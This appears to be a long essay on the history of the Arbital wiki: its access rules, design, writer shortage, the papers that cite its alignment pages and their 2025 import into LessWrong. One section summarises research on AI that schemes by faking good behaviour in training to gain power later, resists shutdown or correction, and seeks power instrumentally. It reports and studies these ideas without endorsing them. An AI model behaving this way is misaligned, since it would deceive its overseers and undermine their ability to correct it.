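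Andreev defended building first by arguing that a working product would let the team try many things, but he conceded that they tried only a few. By spring 2017 he had partly accepted the critics' approach. When a reader of *What's up with Arbital?* called the first site an expensive way to test demand, he replied that he would interview bloggers about the next one and was preparing a graphic to test its main selling points. He still thought that "sometimes you just have to go ahead and build the thing". The reader who proposed the three tests did not claim that Arbital's failure proved the case for them, since most startups fail anyway.

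### Who could use the site, and when

How much the shortage of writers reveals depends on whether Arbital was ever open to them. People who followed the site remembered its openness differently, partly because the rules changed several times and separate rules applied to reading, writing and commenting.

| Period | Access |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | Private beta for MIRI |
| Early 2016 | Public pages, but only invited people could comment or edit |
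| From about May 2016 | Any logged-in user could create a page, and reviewers decided whether to list it under mathematics |
| December 2016 | Closed beta of the discussion version, with a few people admitted at a time |
| Spring 2017 | Open registration, but most comments needed approval |

Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, Yudkowsky's appeal for investors, describes the early restriction. It is undated but probably from around the beginning of 2016. Yudkowsky was waiting for features such as karma thresholds, which would let users do more as their scores rose. According to Arbital's first authoring guide, which existed by 11 May, the site would open only for mathematics at first, "barring special exceptions". Andreev's newer guide appeared on 10 May, and its last revision, in August, said that every logged-in user could create pages.

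The team had found a way to open the site without karma by having reviewers check new pages. Under Arbital's instructions for submitting a page, authors could skip review once they had submitted enough good pages. Arbital's page on user groups describes five ranks, from unregistered visitors, who could only read, to arbiters, who settled disputes and chose the reviewers.

This was a lot of hierarchy for about a dozen regular writers. Bruylant also told them that their opinions were always worth hearing but that they should not expect the final say over pages they had created.

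Arbital was fairly open in the second half of 2016, but mainly for mathematics. Its page on scope excluded even the history of mathematics, biographies of mathematicians and most applied mathematics. People could write about these topics, but their pages stayed unlisted and did not appear in anyone else's search results. The instructions also describe no way for a newcomer to get a page listed on AI alignment, the subject that Arbital's founders most wanted to explain.

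In 2017, some readers of *What's up with Arbital?* still thought they needed an invitation. One asked whether the site had ever left its closed beta, another had tried to create an account and failed, and a third had heard about a waiting list. Andreev, puzzled, asked whether they meant the comments and replied that registration worked "right now". Nobody gave a date, so they may have tried during the closed beta a few months earlier or met a fault that the team later fixed.

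The other half of the confusion came from the rule that a blog's owner had to approve each comment. Andreev thought the rule was fair, because anyone could start a blog and make the same decisions there. His critics pointed out that most blogs publish comments unless somebody objects, and that a site that refuses them by default will be less popular. Andreev also wrote in his overview of the features that some pages had comments turned off or restricted to keep the discussion good.

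Arbital's stored data show that the rule still applied in September 2019, 20 months after Andreev announced that he was closing the company. An outsider could propose a change to the site's front description or a comment on it, but could not make either directly. Someone proposed two changes that month.

Andreev admitted that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, though he could not say when. He thought a bigger problem was that they had never decided what people should do on the site. When readers complained that nobody had really invited them, he told them to treat his post as an invitation, although he had also announced in it that he was starting work on a different platform.

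### Slow pages and few links

Some visitors had trouble loading Arbital's lists of pages. One reader found the mathematics and alignment lists blank and guessed that the site did not work in their browser. Andreev replied that the lists might just be slow to load. Another reader, on a fast computer, saw only the navigation bar for about ten seconds, and then the browser stopped responding for perhaps ten more before the list appeared. When the reader who had offered to write about set theory asked what the site already had, Andreev sent them to the same mathematics list and warned them that it was slow.

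Few people came across the alignment pages by chance. After the company closed, a reader searched Google for links to Arbital from LessWrong and found none outside LessWrong's little-read wiki. The search missed some links, including one in another reader's post to Yudkowsky's page on "rescuing the utility function". That second reader had found Arbital only by accident, when somebody mentioned it on a small forum for alignment researchers.

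A third reader thought Yudkowsky was deliberately not publicizing the pages until the product was finished. The reader estimated that sharing the best ones on Facebook once a month would have brought ten to a hundred times as many readers, and believed Yudkowsky knew this. The explanation fits Yudkowsky's view that users should come after the software, but he did not always follow that view, since he promoted the mathematics version on Facebook in 2016.

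Holding back can be sensible. One participant in the discussion of the postmortem argued that an online community has two main inputs: the users and attention it starts with, and the quality of its culture, rules and software. The second determines whether the community grows or shrinks, and growth compounds:

users after *t* months = starting users × (1 + monthly growth)ᵗ.

A site that starts with 100 users and grows by 5 per cent a month has about 323 after two years, while one that starts with 1,000 and shrinks by 5 per cent a month has about 292. On these figures, Yudkowsky was right to care more about the design than about early publicity. But measuring the growth rate requires users. With 100 users, 5 per cent is only five people a month, which is hard to tell from chance, and with fewer than 20 regular writers it is one person at most.

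The participant who proposed this model used it to argue against Yudkowsky. Other people had built the original LessWrong to his specification, and he had written a series of posts about the culhe wanted there. It still declined while the rationalist community grew, and he stopped wanting to use it. Another reader thought it very strange to call the site a failure, because it had produced excellent writing for years and faded only when nobody maintained it. The first participant replied that a community's need for constant attention is evidence against trying to work everything out in advance. The example makes Yudkowsky's confidence in an untested design less persuasive, though it does not show that his rewards for Arbital would have failed.

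The mathematics section after May 2016 was the closest Arbital came to an open trial. It attracted only about a dozen regulars, which suggests that opening the site earlier would not have been enough to keep writers, though slow pages and the review of new work may have driven some away. The section did not test Yudkowsky's claim, because it did not have his rewards. The company's failure does not support either side, since both expected the versions it released to attract few writers.

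### A design in one person's head

Somebody would have to build what Yudkowsky had in mind to find out whether he was right. Andreev agreed there was a good case that nobody had fully tried it, but he thought trying it was impossible because the exact design was "locked inside Eliezer's head". Yudkowsky would always hold up the work unless the team found someone who thought like him and could join full time. They had looked for such a person without success.

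The reader who had called Arbital untried thought "impossible" was a strange word for this, because Yudkowsky could type up his thoughts, or explain the design to someone who recorded the conversation, and the company could publish its notes. Oliver Habryka, who joined Arbital after Andreev went on his break in early 2017 and later led the relaunch of LessWrong, doubted that this would work. He thought that what Yudkowsky had written down was too incomplete for others to work out how he was thinking, and that even after several long conversations with him, people would quickly propose things Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas. Habryka was judging partly from other people's experience, since he had not talked to Yudkowsky himself while working at Arbital. He thought Soares probably understood the design well but was just as busy as Yudkowsky.

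Andreev estimated that if exact instructions for the part they had built would fill 200 pages, the whole design would need more than 1,300 at the same level of detail. Yudkowsky had written 55. One reader thought that people who could not write a clear specification should not be running a software project. Another asked why the document could not supply just the main ideas and leave the details to other people. Andreev answered that the main ideas were hard to get right too, and that if a team departed from the specification, he expected Yudkowsky to say the result would work less well or not at all.

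That answer makes the defence very hard to test. If another team built its own version and failed, anyone could blame the failure on differences from the original. Yudkowsky may still be right about the rewards, but outsiders have no description of them to examine and no site that used them.

Relying on one designer had also made it harder to tell whether the existing features were any good. Andreev knew the startup investor Paul Graham's advice that founders may begin by building for a single user, but he thought this worked only if that person used the product heavily and resembled later users. He decided that Yudkowsky met neither condition. Very few people write explanations as long and complicated as Yudkowsky's, and the closest group Andreev could think of was college textbook writers. Some features solved a problem that only Yudkowsky had, and Andreev often joked that they would end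 up with a website only one person could use. In the end, Yudkowsky did not use all of those features either.

Yet he also remembered complicated, messy features that suddenly made sense and then seemed obvious. In 2018 he still thought Arbital was a good piece of software and was astonished by the vision behind it, but he did not recommend rebuilding it. He thought people would do better to start their own project and borrow what they liked from Arbital. The two features he missed most were greenlinks and claims, both of which Habryka's team already wanted to build for LessWrong.

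## The view that the pages succeeded without a community

Most people who argued over Arbital's failure judged it as a wiki, and a wiki needs writers. Someone who judges it as a collection of essays can conclude that its well-explained pages succeeded, since people learn from and cite textbook chapters that have one author and no later editors. On this view, the lack of a second editor matters mainly to people who wanted a collaboratively edited encyclopedia like Wikipedia.

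In 2015, Andreev thought that a tool useful only to Yudkowsky would not be a bad result. Two years later, a reader of *What's up with Arbital?* told him that a system Yudkowsky was happy with had some value in itself, and possibly a great deal, depending on what one thought of MIRI and the alignment problem. Someone else, commenting on *Arbital postmortem*, rated the alignment pages above *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, for giving people a concrete understanding of AI safety.

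The LessWrong team agreed in 2025. In a comment recommending *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* to the site's readers, the writer called the pages still "excellent resources". The writer now understood even familiar ideas such as corrigibility more clearly, and had not known the idea of epistemic and instrumental efficiency before. The team had just put work into importing the pages, so it was not a neutral judge.

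The software's contribution depends on whether Yudkowsky would have written the pages without it. In 2017 Andreev said that Yudkowsky relied heavily on Arbital's features and was using "basically all of them", though he later said that some went unused. But Yudkowsky had written a great deal on LessWrong before Arbital existed, so he would probably have written about alignment somewhere, though perhaps not as a web of linked pages with a name for each problem.

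### Papers that cite Arbital

Citations are better evidence than praise because they come from people writing up their own work. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites four Arbital pages on related themes, including *Vingean uncertainty*. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, cites nine, including *Context disaster*, *Corrigibility* and *Pivotal act*. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) both cite *Problem of fully updated deference*. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) builds its argument on Goodhart's Curse and credits Yudkowsky for it.

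That makes at least five works and 15 different pages. Examples from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find.

The 2024 paper is the most telling because its authors work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and include Stuart Russell, whose approach Yudkowsky challenges in his page on deference. They start from an earlier model, the off-switch game, in which an AI can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The human and the AI have the same payoff, and the human knows everything the AI knows. If the AI is unsure whether the human would want the action, it does best to wait for approval.

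Garber and colleagues drop the assumption about what the human knows. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
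| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, she has only the version to go on. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1. The pair do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which she then refuses on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0:

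(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

More information does not always help, either. In a variant with three versions, the AI asks less often when the woman can see the full version number than when she can see only the first digit.

The paper also proves that an AI which observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. This is very close to Yudkowsky's point that an AI has no reason to give way once it has learnt what people know. But the AI in the game shares the human's true payoff, so the human loses nothing when it acts alone. Yudkowsky's AI is dangerous because its target may differ from what people value, and the game leaves that possibility out.

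Yudkowsky's page is still relevant because later work has not settled the dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that many agents would want to shut down when asked, because a request is a sign that carrying on risks catastrophe. This is a version of the hope that Yudkowsky attacked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is closer to his view, since its title lists two requirements besides uncertainty. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank any amount of another. For example, no gain on a task could justify blocking a shutdown.

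A paper can cite a page without using it carefully. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* says that optimising for a measure, "however weakly", makes people more likely to miss their real target. It concludes that aligning an advanced AI by optimising its algorithms and behaviour, without engaging with its mind, is less likely to work than people might think. Yudkowsky's page does not support such a sweeping claim about optimisation, because it includes Garrabrant's counterexample, in which harder optimisation brings more of what people want.

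The reference lists also differ on who wrote the pages. Carey and Everitt give the author as "Arbital", while *Unpredictability of AI* gives no author for the four pages it cites and misspells the site's name in one entry. Carlsmith credits *Corrigibility* to Yudkowsky, although Arbital's index lists it under Soares. He dates only one of his nine Arbital entries. Without the name and year that come with a book chapter, writers can lose credit for their work, and readers cannot easily tell how old an explanation is.

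### When a term outlives its page

Continued research on corrigibility is weak evidence that researchers read Arbital. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) cites the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, and Garber and colleagues also use that paper when they define the term. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital too, so a reader may get much the same ideas from either source. A researcher who needs a reference can cite the conventional paper instead of a wiki page.

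The word "corrigibility" has since become familiar enough that language models associate it with other ideas in their training text, including ethical reasoning and balancing several parties' interests. These associations interfere with training a model simply to help people correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) therefore introduces a made-up synonym, "anapartistic", for an AI that treats itself as a flawed tool and helps the person in charge to fix it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a similar aim, an AI that reasons, as if from its developers' point of view, that it is incomplete and needs outside correction. A reader who knows the word "anapartistic" would have no obvious way to find the Arbital page.

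Newer papers also warn that a corrigible AI, which lets its makers repair a bad goal, may equally let someone replace a good goal with one that benefits only a few. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls for care over who may update a system, what they may change and through which channels, and mentions regulation and oversight bodies as possible safeguards.

The page on "pivotal act" was less successful. Yudkowsky defines the term there as an act that would make a large positive difference to things a billion years in the future. The LessWrong team lists it among the concepts that people misunderstand. Preventing such misunderstandings is a main purpose of a concept page, so either too few people read this one or it did not explain the term clearly enough.

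### How two pages have aged

Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages before anyone had built a large language model. *Context disaster*, which the LessWrong team ranks third in its selection, is about what researchers now call misgeneralisation. *Scheming AIs* cites the page alongside two papers with "goal misgeneralization" in their titles, but someone searching only for the newer term could easily miss Arbital.

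The questions have changed as well. Many of Yudkowsky's examples start with an agent that already has a goal, often one its programmers defined, whereas Carlsmith starts with training and asks which goal it would produce. Suppose a system earns a reward for collecting gold coins. It might come to value the coins, something that usually goes with them, or the reward itself. It might also want something unrelated, such as paperclips, and collect coins because doing well in training would help it gain power later. Carlsmith calls this last kind of system a schemer. All of these systems could look equally good during training.

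One argument for expecting schemers is that so many goals would give a system a reason to scheme. Carlsmith tests it with an invented figure of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the range of goals, 100 extra steps would cancel that advantage, and he understands that a very large training run may have more than a million steps. The number of goals is therefore weak evidence unless one also knows how strongly training selects among them. He still gives scheming substantial weight, based on a version of the argument that he calls "hazy". Someone who wants to know how likely a context disaster is in a modern system needs this kind of analysis as well as Yudkowsky's page.

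The name of *Convergent instrumental strategies* has lasted better, but a reader of the page in 2026 would miss most of the debate about the idea. The page explains that some subgoals, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for a very broad range of final goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical model meant to establish results of this kind. Thorstad examines that model and a leading informal defence of the idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He concludes that neither supports a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious threat to humanity's survival.

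Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, if one option lets an agent reach outcomes A, B and C, and another lets it reach C, D and E, neither gives more power for every purpose. An option that opens up all five outcomes clearly gives more power than either, which fits Tarsney's conclusion that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

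Researchers can now also look for these tendencies in real models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests saved versions of OLMo-3, an open language model, from different points in its training. The researchers use six groups of tasks to prompt the model for signs of the classic instrumental drives. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers use a threshold of 0.5 to measure how often such reasoning appears. The method measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do if it had real power, but nobody could have gathered this kind of evidence when Yudkowsky wrote his page.

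Authors were supposed to keep Arbital's concept pages current, so leaving out a 2026 paper is a fault in those pages, though it would not be in a book chapter from 2016. *Context disaster* needs little more than a new name and some links to later work, while *Convergent instrumental strategies* needs a fair account of its critics. An outside editor could do much of this without imitating Yudkowsky's voice or settling the disputes.

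### Who read them

The LessWrong team thought that most of Arbital's content had fewer readers than its quality deserved, perhaps because the platform never took off. Andreev wrote in 2018 that if he worked on AI safety explanations again, the bottleneck would be good content "and people actually reading it".

Nobody appears to have published full readership figures for the alignment pages. Citations cannot show how many people read them, since it takes only one researcher to cite a page and a thousand students could learn from it without citing it. Researchers also sometimes cite pages that don't suit a general reader. Only six of the 15 cited pages are in the LessWrong team's selection, and three of those are in its second tier, for good pages that are less accessible or of narrower interest. One of the three is *Problem of fully updated deference*, the only page cited by more than one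 of the five works. Garber and colleagues consulted it in August 2024, more than six years after Andreev announced that he was closing the company.

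## The move of the pages into LessWrong

Researchers could still open Arbital's pages in August 2024, but the site had been deteriorating for years. MIRI was to receive the software when the company closed, and a few people, including one of the investors, wanted Andreev to make the code public. He thought this would probably happen, but it is unclear whether it did.

Taking over the site would have been an unattractive job. Andreev had built its screens with the first version of Angular, a toolkit for web pages, and had switched to other tools for his blogging platform because he thought they were much better. He also recalled that his team had needed to keep tuning the software so that everything loaded at a reasonable speed, and after 2017 there was no team left to do this.

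### The volunteer copies

In 2019 Emma Borhanian found Arbital "unusably slow" and hard to search. Borhanian, posting as emmab, used *Arbital Scrape V2* to offer LessWrong readers a copy they could download and browse on their own computers. A program had fetched the pages one by one and saved them as plain web pages, with almost no interactive software except what displays formulas.

Patrick Stevens, one of Arbital's most productive volunteers, who had written many of the pages on group theory, was grateful. He commented that he had asked for a copy of the site's data about a year earlier and was told it was too difficult. He therefore had no easy way to export his own work.

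A reader noticed that the first copy lacked Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. Emmab's second post, *arbital scrape v2*, announced a version with the missing pages, working formulas and links between pages. Another volunteer put the copy on obormot.net. By 28 June 2019 people could also read it through GreaterWrong, an alternative site for browsing LessWrong. Borhanian's online copy includes two changes that a user proposed to Arbital's front description on 23 September 2019, so Borhanian must have fetched at least some pages again after that.

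Borhanian also published the program for copying Arbital, which is separate from the code that ran the site, on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Two licences let anyone reuse the program, but Borhanian first disabled the part that fetched pages so that people would not download everything again without good reason. Arbital's text had its own licence, explained on a page that Bruylant added in July 2016, and Borhanian put the program on GitHub only after learning what that licence was.

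The copies also served as a rough test of Arbital's features, since they kept the text and dropped most of the features. One reader found "a lot of good stuff" that they had not known about. Another thought the copy fitted their own analysis, in which the elaborate wiki features had never made the content more than about 30 per cent more valuable than it would have been in an existing format and venue. The comment gives no basis for that figure. But it is hard to dispute that the alignment pages were useful without most of the features, because people kept linking to the GreaterWrong copy for years. A commenter under *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* said that copy had no controls for choosing between lenses and no probability votes on claims, but called it "a really good resource for linking to". The Bayes guide depended much more on Arbital's features, since its wording changed with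 the reader.

People could edit pages only on the original site, because none of the copies were editable. By early 2025, new users could no longer register there, existing users could no longer log in, and the site loaded slowly or not at all. Authors therefore could not update the concept pages they were supposed to keep current.

### Branwen's warning about parallel versions

Habryka was running LessWrong by then, and in 2024 he considered moving the pages there. He explained his thinking in an exchange with Gwern Branwen, a writer who has spent years revising the long essays on his website. Branwen later published the exchange as *Proposal* (Branwen and Habryka, 2024). Habryka wrote that Arbital was "going through another round of slowly rotting away". Its search was broken, and restrictions in Google's hosting service made it very hard to repair.

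His second motive was to get LessWrong to produce more writing like Branwen's, which people can cite as a stable reference because its author keeps updating it. LessWrong had wiki pages, but they mostly served as tags for posts, and Habryka had never let people make personal ones because readers would have had nowhere to find them. Importing Arbital's pages seemed a natural time to make a final push for this kind of writing.

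Branwen replied that a wiki with several versions of each page is hard to design. People tired of fighting for consensus on Wikipedia keep founding rivals where everyone can have their own version, and the rivals end up abandoned. He knew of none that had really succeeded. His explanation was that wikis attract very little editing, and parallel versions divide it among too many pages. Soon even the original author of each version stops editing it, and then the whole wiki fails. The wikis that last have one shared text, which a small group mostly writes and controls, such as a few devoted fans on film and game wikis or the moderators on Reddit's wikis.

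Editing effort thins out quickly when each page has several versions. Arbital had 198 pages on alignment. If a wiki of that size got 100 edits a month, an invented figure, each page would get one about every two months. With three versions of every page, each version would get one about every six months.

Branwen gave Arbital as an example, but it supports his argument only weakly. Arbital was short of writers from the start, and many of its pages never had a second version. It had a "Needs lenses" tag for pages that offered only a technical introduction. Arbital does show that allowing people to write rival versions is not enough to get them to do it.

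He also doubted that LessWrong's users would enjoy writing an anonymous summary of what everyone thinks, since much of what they post is personal. He had stopped editing the English Wikipedia himself, partly because other editors kept removing the quotations and amusing details that he liked. His proposal tried to give people a shared text and a place of their own on the same page:

1. At the top is a shared entry, which anyone can edit and which states only what most people accept.
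2. Below it come personal entries, each under its author's name. Only the author can edit one, and it can hold an argument, a list of links or a complaint about the shared entry.
3. Each personal entry has a short, predictable address and lists the pages that link to it, so its author can use it to find old comments and posts.
4. If nobody objects, an author can move material from a personal entry into the shared one.

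Branwen hoped that people would write a lot this way without setting out to. Somebody would link to an entry in a comment, add a clarification to their own version a week later, and eventually find they had the material for a proper page. They would not need the confidence to announce their own website. The scheme addresses two of Yuan's complaints about Arbital, since writers would get credit and could start from a remark they already wanted to make, but it would not give them more readers.

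### Habryka's objection

Habryka thought this overlooked what he called the ontology problem. People who write personal wikis divide a subject up in their own way, and he thought that was part of what made such wikis good. Branwen's scheme puts each personal entry under a shared title, but an author's idea may not match any title that other people would choose. Habryka's example was Branwen's essay on the mistakes of Light, the murderer in the manga *Death Note*. No shared wiki would have an entry on that, and Branwen's site would be worse without it.

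He had noticed that collaborative wikis do well when their subject already has clear parts. Video games are ideal because the programmers have probably written separate code for enemies, attacks and levels, and fans can give each of these a page. Wikis decay when people can reasonably divide the subject in many ways.

AI alignment looks much more like the second kind of subject. On Arbital, Yudkowsky wrote mostly about failures and Christiano about systems to build, and neither had made a mistake that an editor could correct. To combine their work, someone would have had to choose between two outlines of the field or write a third.

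Branwen answered that a personal entry would not need a shared one above it. The researcher Alexander Turner, for instance, could create an entry called "Reward is not the optimization target" and collect his posts and comments there. If other people took up the phrase, somebody could copy his entry into a new shared one. The *Death Note* essay had been finished since about 2013 and was really a post. Only parts of it belonged in a wiki, such as its list of ways information leaks out of computers, which grows whenever somebody discovers another.

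This solves the practical half of Habryka's problem, because every author gets a page and a stable address. But the shared entries would still need a common outline, and Branwen conceded that they could grow messily and that administrators would have to tidy them up, as on any wiki.

### What LessWrong imported

The LessWrong team announced on 20 February 2025 that it had imported Arbital's public pages with MIRI's help, instead of trying to rescue the old site. It had redesigned its own wiki pages a few weeks earlier, partly to find bugs in advance. The team also rebuilt many of Arbital's features, but not all of them were available for new writing.

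| Arbital feature | What users can do with it on LessWrong |
|---|---|
| Lenses | Add a new one to a wiki page, and link to it directly |
| Summaries | Write one or more for the preview that appears over a link |
| Redlinks | Make one by linking to a wiki address that has no page yet |
| Claims | Embed a proposition and record a probability |
| Likes | Like a page or a lens under their own name |
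| Guides, requisites, page speeds | Use them on imported pages only, as readers |

Claims took little work to restore because LessWrong had once had embedded predictions that worked almost identically. Those predictions depended on a service run by another organisation, Ought, and became read-only when Ought shut it down. The team also let users create wiki pages that were not tags, which LessWrong had not allowed before. In this respect, a newcomer to LessWrong in 2025 had more freedom than one on Arbital, where new pages were reviewed.

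The last row of the table lists the features that gave Arbital's engineers the most trouble. Authors cannot use them for new pages, so nobody can write a better explanation of odds and add it to the routes in the Bayes guide, which will stay as Yudkowsky and the team laid them out in 2016. Not supporting these features for new pages was probably sensible, because the path system had never had enough pages to work well. But it means LessWrong did not revive the part of the design that most clearly set Arbital apart from an ordinary wiki.

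Likes also changed. On Arbital they were meant to earn authors karma. On LessWrong a like has the same weight as the user's strong vote, the heavier of the two votes the site offers on posts, but it doesn't add to anyone's karma. Likes instead determine the order of pages on a central list, the Concepts page. The list ranks each page by its best-liked version, so a page with 30 points and a lens with 50 ranks above a page with 40. Writers can see who liked their work, but unlike a good post, a good wiki page does nothing for their standing on the site.

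The team also planned to redirect links from arbital.com to the matching pages on LessWrong. It first needed Yudkowsky's approval, which it thought might require substantial changes to the new pages. It hoped to finish within a few weeks, but it is unclear whether it did. The redirects matter most to people who follow old citations, because the papers that cite Arbital give arbital.com addresses, and that site could barely load.

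### Lenses as a way to settle edits

The announcement invited people to edit, especially the stubs, redlinks and unfinished pages. The higher bar for editing good pages written in one author's voice protects the writing that made the import worthwhile, but it leaves outsiders with the gaps in Yudkowsky's work, which are often the hardest places to start.

Someone who wants to change a good page substantially is supposed to write a lens, a separate version that leaves the old one in place. According to a reply to a reader's question under *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the central problem of any wiki is choosing which edits to accept. With lenses, readers like whichever version they prefer and the most-liked one moves to the front, so nobody has to win an argument over the edits first. The reply adds that wikis often read as though a committee wrote them, and that lenses allow more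 individual authorship.

On LessWrong, lenses compete for the top place on a page, which is close to the arrangement Branwen had warned about. His scheme kept a shared entry permanently on top to give people a reason to pool their work.

The competition also favours the version written first. Suppose the existing version of a page has 60 points and each new reader's like is worth 5. A rival needs 13 likes to overtake it, all from people who opened a second tab and read at least some of both versions. A well-known page might attract that many careful readers, but an obscure one could take years to do so. The reply acknowledges that lenses help only once a wiki has solved the problem of "does anyone care about this wiki?"

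Letting people add a second version of a page does not help with small corrections. If Yudkowsky wrongly calls Deep Blue a world champion in his summary, or a page lacks a reference to a recent paper, writing a second version of the whole page would be an absurd way to fix it. For these changes, somebody still has to accept an edit to the original.

Readers disagreed about what a lens was. Some thought it was one person's opinionated view of a subject, and others thought it was a version for a particular audience, such as programmers or philosophers. Readers suggested "version", "variant" and "perspective" as clearer names. Both interpretations have some basis, since Arbital did not want lenses used for disputes, whereas LessWrong introduced them as "opinionated tabs". On LessWrong, a critic of *Convergent instrumental strategies* could reasonably put the case against it in a lens. That is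 an improvement for a subject with so many open disputes, though a reader who opens only the first tab will miss the criticism.

### The reading list

The path system could not put the alignment pages in order for new readers on LessWrong, so the team made a list by hand, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. It has 38 entries in two tiers of 19. One page, *Advanced agent properties*, appears in both tiers, and the second entry covers two pages that belong together. The first tier is for pages that are pleasant to read, and starts with *AI safety mindset*. The second includes *Goodhart's Curse*, *Utility indifference* and a few pages on mathematics, and ends with Yudkowsky's appeal for investors, included to explain how the other pages came to exist.

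The team put the most appealing pages first, except where a reader starting at the top would then miss a major prerequisite. Arbital's software was meant to work out an order for each reader, but the team, with the help of its paid test readers, made one order for everybody. A fixed list cannot skip what a reader already knows, but it needs no questionnaire or record of the reader, and a few people could finish it without waiting for anyone to write more pages.

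The team itself selected about 30 of the 198 alignment pages. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection, so it is not a guide to which ideas they consider most important. Readers can reach the other pages through links and the Concepts page.

Even on an active forum, the wiki pages needed a dated post to bring in readers, although they were designed to work without one. The team published the list as a wiki page and then again as an ordinary post, "to ensure visibility". The post reached 209 points, and the site's moderators selected it for wider circulation.

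### What readers did with the pages

LessWrong keeps a history of each wiki page, which since the import has included changes to lenses and summaries. These histories, and the Alignment Forum's history for *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, load only in a browser that runs JavaScript. Nobody appears to have published totals from them. It is therefore unknown how many substantive edits outsiders had made to the listed pages by late 2026, or how many new lenses, comments and likes had been added.

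The first reactions were warm but mostly about how the site worked. Readers reported a broken link on the pivotal act entry, which the team fixed, and errors in the category theory page that the import may have caused. One wrote that they were excited about the wiki and "might write some". Another could not find the button to make a lens because the menu that should have contained it was empty at first.

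A third reader, close to the kind Arbital had hoped for, wanted to dispute part of *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, in which Yudkowsky answers an objection to one of his main claims. But clicking "comment" replaced the article with a box for questions and proposed changes. The reader was told that the wording should probably change, but that comments should be less prominent on wiki pages than on posts because more of them would go out of date. That is reasonable for a reference work, though it gives critics less reason to write there than under a post.

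The early likes are weak evidence of readers' opinions. Someone complained that a page collecting quotations had 136 posts attached to it but no likes, which buried it on the Concepts page. The person who replied explained that they and Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, had gone through the pages together and given many of the likes so far. So two people largely determined the order that newcomers saw. They resembled the small group of curators that Branwen described on successful wikis, but such a group also has to keep writing and correcting the pages.

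The same reader asked for a prominent list of recent changes, arguing that a community of editors needs a place to follow and encourage one another's work. Kulveit had said much the same about the Czech Wikipedia. The reply addressed the reader's other points but not this one, and confirmed that only administrators could sort pages into categories. Someone else asked for a list of the pages a given user had worked on, since the site showed every edit separately, and learnt that none existed yet.

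Two pages on the reading list, *Goodhart's Curse* and *Convergent instrumental strategies*, still lack the later work on their subjects. They are a small sample of the list's 38 entries, and others may be more current. But both cover well-known ideas and needed additions more than rewriting, so they should have been among the easier pages to update.

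## What other wikis on similar subjects show

Arbital's history alone is not enough to explain why it ran short of writers, because the site also had few readers, unfinished software and a plan that kept changing. Some later wikis had what Arbital lacked, so comparing them with Arbital is a rough way to test the possible explanations.

The main disagreement is over whether anyone could have fixed the shortage of writers. Andreev thought almost nobody explains things for free. If he was right, one or two people will write nearly all of an explanatory wiki, even one with open editing and a ready audience. Yuan and Kulveit thought people write when they have readers, credit and others to write with, so a wiki attached to a busy forum should attract a broad group of editors. Yudkowsky blamed the lack of rewards. If he was right, contributions should rise when a wiki adds rewards. Several critics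 thought the team had only needed to open the site early and ask people to write, in which case a wiki that does both should soon find writers.

People also disagreed about paying contributors. A wiki can hire someone to write its pages, or it can offer prizes at the start and hope people keep contributing afterwards. Andreev thought there would never be enough money to pay for all the writing needed. This is less of a worry for anyone who judges Arbital's pages as a collection of essays, because one paid author could write something worth reading without a second editor.

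### The Effective Altruism Wiki

The closest case is the Effective Altruism Wiki, part of the EA Forum. Users can edit its pages, which double as the Forum's tags for grouping posts by topic. It also had a paid editor, Pablo Stafforini. Max Daniel, who recommended a grant for it in 2021, worried that most such wikis fail, and cited Arbital as one example. But he thought people in the effective altruism movement badly wanted concrete ways to help, and hoped many students, researchers and professionals would contribute in their spare time.

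Stafforini and Daniel then commissioned an outside review from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small research group. In December 2021, Sempere reported in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* that the wiki had received $51,200 in two grants and held about 115,000 words. Of these, 32,000 came from an older site called EA Concepts. Stafforini had written 65,000 of the rest and volunteers 18,000, a little over a fifth of the new text.

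The edits were even more concentrated. Stafforini had made 2,142 and Michael Aird, a volunteer researcher, had made 734. The other 34 people had made 299 between them, less than a tenth of the total, and the most active of them had made 49. Sempere counted only people who had taken part in an editing drive that spring, and his list does not seem to include Stafforini's paid assistant, so the paid share of edits was probably higher.

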